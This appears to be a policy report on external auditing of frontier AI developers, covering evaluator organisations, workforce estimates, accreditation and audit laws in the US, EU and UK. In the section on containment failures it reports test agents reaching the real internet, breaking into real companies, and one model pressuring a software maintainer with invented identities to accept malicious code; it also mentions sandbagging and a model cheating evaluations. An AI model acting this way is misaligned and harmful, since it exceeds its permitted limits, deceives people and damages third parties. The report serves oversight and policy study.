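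Knowing how developers train models matters more now that some auditors can see training records. Someone who has never worked on a large training run may not recognise which rewards could have taught a model to deceive, or notice that a log is missing. Most people with that experience work for developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say the same is true of people with frontier safety expertise in general.

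Evaluators also need a great deal of computing power. In March 2026 thieves began using METR's account with a model developer, and over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR (2026) said it was slow to notice partly because its ordinary evaluations use so many. The developer had given METR the credits for free. Few small evaluators could afford to buy that much computing power, so in practice they depend on the companies they examine to provide it.

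The remaining two parts are protecting secrets and containing the tested model. To protect secrets, METR restricts most logins to approved devices and lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Containment means preventing the model from acting on anything outside the test. An agent that escapes a cyber test can harm people with no connection to the audit, whereas a leaked secret mainly harms the developer, at least at first.

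### What each kind of organisation can do

Research non-profits have done much of the most thorough work so far. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is strongest at assessing what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the AI safety forum Alignment Forum, METR said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It did that work under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. METR now has much better terms, but it still examines only selected risks and leaves subjects such as biological weapons to others.

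Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research are more specialised. Transluce focuses on methods for examining a model's internals, SecureBio on biological risks, and Redwood on controlling agents that may be untrustworthy. None of the non-profits has much experience examining a whole company. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety and security culture.

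Politics may also limit how much American companies use these groups. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the evaluators best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The White House Accord suggests that officials have become less distrustful, but a signatory that wants to please them still has some reason to hire a consultancy instead.

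Specialist companies have similar technical skills and can grow by selling products. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. It also makes a tool for monitoring coding agents. Goodfire interprets the internal activity of models, which few auditors can do, but this work only partly shows whether a company is managing its risks well. Irregular specialises in cyber tests and worked with AISI on how token budgets affect them. Vals AI runs benchmarks of professional work in fields such as law and finance. These help buyers compare models but provide little evidence about misuse or a developer's conduct.

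A larger company can offer governments more testing capacity than they could easily build themselves. In February 2025 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, agreed to develop evaluations with the American government's institute. Scale argued that public in-house testing would be costly and slow to build and was unlikely to meet demand. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale, so a government that relied on the company would have needed another evaluator for Meta's models.

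Consultancies and accredited assurance firms have the people and procedures for examining large organisations. Accenture employs more than 700,000 people, but only a small fraction could test a frontier model. It relies on Faculty, an AI company it acquired, for that work. Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessment firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a system for identifying and handling risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

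Government institutes can use information that private evaluators cannot. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack data or expertise. For example, government biologists may know from intelligence what has held back real weapons programmes, and can design tests around those obstacles. AISI also studies an unusually wide range of subjects. In 2026 it published work on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, models' influence on people, sabotage of research, and the systems developers use to monitor their own agents.

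Most countries have nothing comparable. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership allows a small institute to join shared exercises and learn from larger institutes. However, Brundage and colleagues note that the institutes' resources vary considerably, and that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts.

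Universities have many people with the right technical skills and often invent the methods that auditors use. They also have close ties to evaluators such as Transluce, whose chief executive was an assistant professor at Berkeley and whose chief scientist was a researcher at MIT when the AI Evaluator Forum announced its launch speakers. But academics have teaching duties and an incentive to publish quickly, and it is hard to keep an unreleased model secure in a department with many visiting students. Universities are therefore better suited to supplying auditors and methods than to conducting whole audits.

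| Organisation | Legal form | Home country | Specialism | Staff or funding, where known | Frontier developers examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | United States | Autonomous ability, loss of control | Under 50 staff; $71 million in new commitments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon |
| Transluce | Non-profit | United States | Alignment tests, model internals | – | OpenAI |
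| SecureBio | Non-profit | United States | Biological risks | – | Anthropic |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | United States | Control of untrusted agents | – | OpenAI, with METR |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | United Kingdom | Scheming | 15 to 20 staff in January 2026 | OpenAI; all major developers in 2025, by its own account |
| Goodfire | Company | United States | Model internals | Valued at $1.25 billion | OpenAI |
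| Vals AI | Company | United States | Benchmarks of professional work | – | Released models from many developers |
| Irregular | Company | Israel | Cyber security | – | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | United Kingdom | Testing of models and safeguards | Parent has over 700,000 staff | Anthropic |
| Schellman | Company | United States | Security and management standards | – | Anthropic, for its ISO certificate |
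| AISI | Government institute | United Kingdom | Broad, including cyber, biology and sabotage | Over 100 technical staff | Anthropic, OpenAI, Chinese open-weight models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government institute | United States | National security risks | Substantially less than AISI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Chinese open-weight models |
| Princeton's HAL group | University | United States | Comparing AI agents | – | Released models from several developers |

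Nine of these 13 organisations are American, based on where each started or has its main base. The count includes each organisation once, regardless of size, and treats Faculty as British although Accenture is incorporated in Ireland. Apollo is a borderline case because it began in London but is a public benefit corporation, which is an American legal form, and now has an office in San Francisco. If Apollo counts as American, the total is ten.

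Vals AI, Schellman and the Princeton group have no reported role in assessing the safety of a developer's non-public models. Without them, six of the remaining ten organisations in the table are American, or seven if Apollo is counted as American. The table is a selection, and a longer list would probably have a larger share of American organisations. RAND, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, for instance, are American and do relevant work. Brundage and colleagues report that the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are all in the United States or the United Kingdom.

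### The case for accreditation

The White House Accord does not name any auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. A signatory could therefore satisfy it by hiring almost anyone. Assurance firms want to address this through accreditation, in which a recognised body checks that an auditor is competent and impartial before others rely on its work.

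Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that under the present wording two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ vastly in rigour. One evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, leave out the largest risks and issue a favourable report, which customers would mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. The assurance profession has developed such rules over decades in finance, cyber security and privacy.

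A-LIGN, another assurance firm, adds in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A-LIGN and Schellman would both profit from a requirement for accredited assurance, which Schellman already sells, but the argument is sound because a buyer who cannot judge the quality of an audit is likely to choose the cheapest or the quickest.

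The usual objection to having assurance firms audit frontier models is that they do not understand the models well enough. Accreditation works best when experts agree on how to do a task, because the accrediting body can then check whether an assessor does it properly. Experts don't yet agree on how to detect sandbagging or how to score a model that cheats, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR produced three estimates for that model, and an accredited firm could have documented all of them perfectly without knowing which to believe.

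Desai concedes much of this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. As an example of progress, Desai cites a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that sets standards for insuring AI. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is useful for a business buying an AI agent, but it involves much less than investigating whether an unreleased model is hiding its abilities.

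Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme that takes account of the objection. Every accredited auditor would have to show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Separate endorsements would cover specialisms such as alignment, biosecurity and capability evaluation. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role, so the scheme would not exclude the few experts in a new method that has no exam yet.

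Accreditation could begin now for the parts of an audit that have settled methods, including information security, record-keeping, defining scope and handling conflicts of interest. Requiring it for testing dangerous abilities would be premature. An accounting or assurance firm should not lead a frontier audit simply because it has the best procedures. The lead auditor has to decide whether the technical results support the overall conclusion, and a firm that cannot follow a dispute between its specialists will tend to accept whichever answer is easier to document.

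A security certificate may guarantee little. METR, for example, has a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date but not whether staff follow them over time. In 2026, METR had two security incidents caused by everyday lapses.

### Auditors' own security and containment failures

METR's credits were stolen after a researcher put a METR credential on a personal server, which a faulty application exposed to the internet. The credential gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR's outside security consultants found no sign that the attackers got any further. METR has since tightened its rules on personal equipment, begun reviewing applications before researchers make them public, and added spending alerts where it can.

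The May incident came closer to harming developers. METR was warned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through one of its public services. The database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive outputs had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had briefly tried the same service, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

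METR called both incidents near misses. It has separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and increased its monitoring. The attack also confirms one of the developers' worries about outside access, because a small evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for anyone who wants to reach their models.

Containment failures have done more damage to outsiders. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that models had reached the public internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Irregular had misconfigured the environment after telling the models that they had no internet access. In one test, the name of an invented target matched a real web address. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and operated it using credentials it found there. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards.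 OpenAI reported on 4 August that Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, and that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta. Freedman and Hadfield write that Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Nobody detected these break-ins until months later, when Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. When four developers use the same specialist, a mistake in that specialist's setup can affect all of them. Spreading the work among more evaluators would limit the damage from any one mistake, but it would also create more opportunities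 for mistakes.

AISI's failure was of a different kind, because it had deliberately switched on internet access to measure what models could do under conditions like those of a real attacker. It had also disabled the filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, during a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network, some of them acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

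In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after it began, and contained it within about an hour.

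By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also does not know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

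AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without exceeding its limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

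AISI already knew about these dangers. In March it had published a test of whether agents could break out of their containers, and in April it had reported that an agent in one of its own test environments had worked out which organisation was running it. AISI's incident involved no breakout, because the route to the outside was already open. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can stop a run in progress and checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. The incident also gave AISI a better test. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

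AISI also plans an independent review by METR. That is a reasonable choice on technical grounds, though AISI is one of METR's funders.

Given these failures, a developer or regulator should ask for evidence of containment before handing over a model with its safeguards lowered. A good auditor should be able to say who watches a test while it runs and what would make them stop it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on such matters with its testers, including when they must report an incident. Developers would not necessarily be safer testers, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face from inside the company.

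### Whether there are enough auditors for six developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Freedman and Hadfield argue that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cyber security firms and the large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise. They see the obstacle as the lack of a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation, not a shortage of talent. Brundage and colleagues were less optimistic, estimating in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier safety evaluation.

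As a rough calculation, suppose the specialist workforce is 300 people. About 100 of them work for AISI, which a developer cannot simply hire, so 200 remain. If half of those are developing tests, running computer systems or managing at any given time, 100 are free to work with developers.

Continuous coverage of one developer might require five people in each of six fields: the automation of AI research, misalignment and monitoring, biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, information security, and governance. That makes 30 people per developer and 180 for all six developers. On these assumptions, the 100 specialists available could cover only three developers continuously. For comparison, METR has six people at Anthropic and does not cover biology.

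The answer depends heavily on team size. With three people per field, the total falls to 108, which is nearly achievable. The more conventional work could also go to cyber security and assurance firms, which already have many people who can examine information security and governance. If they took over those two fields, the specialists would need to supply 20 people per developer, or 120 in all, and most of the shortage would disappear. Freedman and Hadfield are therefore partly right. The existing firms could take on a third of the work, but they could not quickly replace the specialists in the rest.

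Regular reviews are much more feasible than continuous coverage. METR's November review of one section of Anthropic's risk report took four people 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. If auditors reviewed the four specialist fields at all six developers twice a year, they would need to do 48 such reviews. That would take 2,112 person-weeks, or about 46 full-time people working 46 weeks a year. The present workforce could manage this, but a developer might train and use a new model in the months between reviews.

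More funding would help, and the sums needed are not enormous. METR's job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Salaries for 180 people at the midpoint would total about $71 million a year, roughly what METR raised in commitments in six months. Recruiting is harder, because developers compete for the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers extra training and part-time audit work. They also warn that small auditors may decline the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

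The calculation also treats specialists as interchangeable, but an expert in model internals cannot fill a vacancy in biosecurity, so the scarcest specialism sets the limit. If developers bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once, a biology team at Anthropic could not spend the following month at Google, and six developers would need six biology teams.

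## Who has the power to require an audit

A developer may refuse an audit even when qualified auditors are available. Whether anyone can overrule the refusal depends on whether the developer has promised to be audited, is legally required to be, or is subject to a public authority with the power to inspect it.

A company that has only promised an audit can narrow, delay or abandon it with some damage to its reputation. A company with a legal duty must obtain an audit or risk a penalty, but it usually still picks the auditor, and the state learns mainly what the auditor reports. An authority with the power to inspect decides when and what to examine, and can send its own staff, as American bank regulators do. Nearly all frontier auditing in December 2026 is based on companies' promises. Of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, only the EU has given a public authority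 a specific power to examine frontier models.

### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September is a promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
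2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

A control can work as intended and still be too weak, but the four layers do not require the external auditor to decide whether the controls are good enough or the model is safe.

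The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters. The auditor may therefore start work a month before the company sets the standards for its controls.

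The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review points out. It also sets no technical standards for the audit, does not define an auditor's independence, and does not require the company to show the report to anyone outside. A signatory could give the findings to its board committee and publish nothing. If it refused to hire an auditor, it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

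The federal government's own testing is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but developers choose whether to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a certain computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. The bill has not become law.

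### American state laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not require audits. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual audits, and legislators later removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

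SB 53 can still make a developer's promise of an outside audit enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, so one that commits to an audit in its framework has a legal reason to go through with it. The developer can avoid this risk by putting the commitment in a separate policy.

New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin in January 2027, is broadly similar. Accounts of its audit rules conflict. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. On either account, New York does not require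 regular audits.

Illinois will require audits from 2028 under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The ban on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire. It is less clear whether the ban would stop Accenture, because the act does not define a financial interest and Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is not the same as owning shares.

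### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. For the very largest developers, it would add continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce.

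| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER licensed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| Developers covered, if they have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
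| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Question for the auditor | Did the developer meet the law's requirements, including following its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to state officials and publishes one | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to federal officials and publishes one | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
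| Maximum penalty for refusing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed rules it largely wrote itself, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. A licensed verifier would have to judge whether the rules and safeguards are good enough, which is much closer to what the public wants to know.

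The two texts also differ on access. Illinois entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary "materials", including unredacted documents. The federal bill adds records, personnel and systems, so an auditor could insist on interviewing an engineer or examining the monitoring software. Developers could still impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on the premises. A licensed verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

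A developer that skipped its first Illinois audit would owe at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit costs. Under the federal bill, refusing for a year could cost $365 million. The Illinois penalty is too small to matter financially to a company with billions in revenue, but few companies would want the state's attorney general to sue them for avoiding a safety audit.

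Under the federal bill, a developer that received an unfavourable finding would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix the problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A developer that defied such an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The government could see the full report and the evidence behind it, but a private organisation picked by the developer would still examine the model.

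As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing audit duties, and Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law as one of its targets. Congress could therefore override the only state audit mandate before the first audit took place. In a revised outline of 19 November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

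The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final law. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

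### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act does not itself require the developer to hire an outside evaluator.

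That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they meet their duties under the act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk the developer has identified. The risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer picks the evaluators and includes their reports in a larger report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public is entitled to a summary at most.

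The Code excuses a developer from using external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. Among other conditions, it must be no more capable on relevant tests. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while auditors are scarce, but a developer could easily abuse it by offering terms too poor to attract qualified evaluators.

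OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the act but can try to do so by other means, so it has no explicit duty to use external evaluators.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office its own power to evaluate models, independent of the Code. The Office may use it when a developer's documents do not establish whether a model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work, rather than rely on an auditor the developer chose. It can also demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For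 a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce took effect. The postponements the EU agreed in July apply to high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. However, the EU act regulates models that a developer places on the European market, so it is uncertain whether the AI Office could demand access to a model used only inside an American company, such as the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

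### The United Kingdom

No British statute gives AISI the power to demand a model, a document or an interview. If a developer declines to cooperate, AISI cannot threaten a fine or seek a court order.

Other British regulators have compulsory powers, but for different purposes. The data protection regulator can require an audit of how an organisation handles personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services under the Online Safety Act 2023 and require a report from a skilled outsider, whom it may choose itself. The Competition and Markets Authority can make the largest digital firms demonstrate or test their systems once it has designated them under a 2024 law. These powers might reach a chatbot that leaks personal data or a search product that shuts out rivals. None of them would let a regulator examine an unreleased model to find out whether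 it could help someone build a biological weapon.

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

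A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, is more specific about audits. It would create an AI Authority and require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to allow accredited third parties to audit their processes and systems. The House of Lords passed an earlier version in 2024, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the election, and Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support. This bill would also cover a very large number of businesses, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

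### Whether audits should be compulsory

When audits are optional, the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. If the law required audits, a missing one would be easy to notice. A legal requirement would also keep careful developers from falling behind rivals that skip the checks. AVERI wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. The Associated Press quoted AVERI's Nat Purser as saying that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

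Some developers support required audits. Anthropic supported the Illinois law and sent representatives to the signing, and OpenAI endorsed required third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported Congressman Sam Liccardo's view that both large developers and safety advocates already support auditing. These laws apply only to very large developers, so there is little reason to suspect that the companies support them to burden smaller competitors with the cost, though they may expect the audits to be lenient.

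A legal duty to be audited does not necessarily stop a developer from replacing its auditor. A developer that dislikes a report can hire another auditor under the Illinois law, and can choose another licensed verifier under the federal bill. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislators are considering how to prevent the conflict of interest this creates without expanding government. That will be difficult, because the most promising remedy is for a public body to assign the auditors.

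Industry groups object mainly to the lack of standards. WTOP reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said lawmakers must first decide what an audit would measure and against what standard, and suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO.

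The complaint is overstated for much of the Illinois audit, because an auditor can establish fairly objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether the right executive approved a release. The complaint applies much better to the federal bill's licensed verification. The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and there is no accepted method for weighing faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Lawmakers face a trade-off, because auditors can judge compliance more reliably than adequacy, but adequacy matters more.

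Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the verification model, argues that legislators should not wait for settled methods. The government would license competing verifiers, let them improve their tests and revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. This sensibly avoids writing today's immature tests into law, but catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are good. Suppose a careless verifier keeps approving models that carry a 2% chance of disaster each year. The chance of ten years without a disaster would still be 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 82%. The bill would also let officials revoke a licence for obsolete methods or for departing from an approved plan, and they would have to rely mainly on those grounds.

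Compulsory audits could also make the public too confident. A statement that a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework is easy to mistake for a statement that its models are safe. The statement may also be out of date, since with yearly audits the latest one is on average six months old. The federal bill reduces this problem by requiring a verifier to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

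The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. That goes further than the good-faith protection Brundage and colleagues recommend. Under the bill, a merely careless verifier would not have to pay damages, which removes one of the few financial reasons to be thorough.

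Germer's (2026) more practical criticism, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, is that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but its audit provisions do not specify what a developer must record while it trains or uses a model. An auditor with a legal right to see every log would still lack important evidence if the developer never recorded it. Regulations could specify which records developers must keep.

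The shortage of auditors is a reason to phase in the audit requirement rather than abandon it. The federal bill would give the largest developers at least a year to comply after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier that can take on a client. Illinois's requirement starts on a fixed date in 2028, which gives auditors a deadline but makes no allowance if too few are ready.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators, is harder to prevent. Developers employ most of the experts who could write the standards, and a verifier may have only a handful of possible clients. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report on it every year. Licensing can also give politicians too much influence. Some in the Trump administration have distrusted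 evaluators with ties to effective altruism. An official who shares that distrust could reject METR's application while licensing a consultancy that knows far less about frontier models.

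## What national audit capacity consists of

A government with the right to examine a model still needs people who know how. The EU's AI Office has had that right since August 2026 but buys much of the expertise from outside. Britain has a large testing institute but no law requiring developers to work with it.

National audit capacity is a state's ability to examine frontier models with people, tests, computing power and secure facilities that it controls. It is separate from access to the models and from the legal power to require that access, or to require changes after testing. A state can build capacity with money and a few years' work, and it can pass laws for companies that do business on its territory. But access to a closed model depends on the developer that holds the weights and on any government that can give the developer orders.

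The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test some models without the developer's permission. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models whose weights anyone can download, on its own cyber tasks and simulated networks. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *Blog*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute without access to any closed model could therefore still study roughly what the best of them could do half a year ago, at least in cyber attacks, but it would learn nothing about any company's safeguards or unreleased models.

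Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was harder to test. AISI had the same staff and tools as before but worse access, because it examined the model in July, before the weights were public. It worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the way the model was hosted limited them to some of their cyber tests (CAISI, 2026). Their overall estimate of the model's ability therefore rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks and was less precise than for other models.

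### How Britain built its institute

AISI grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It had just over 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by October 2026.

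In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and had it concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, an announcement by DSIT, the science department it belonged to.

AISI's budget of £66 million a year is large for a government institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October. If the government spreads that over three years, AISI will have about £106 million a year.

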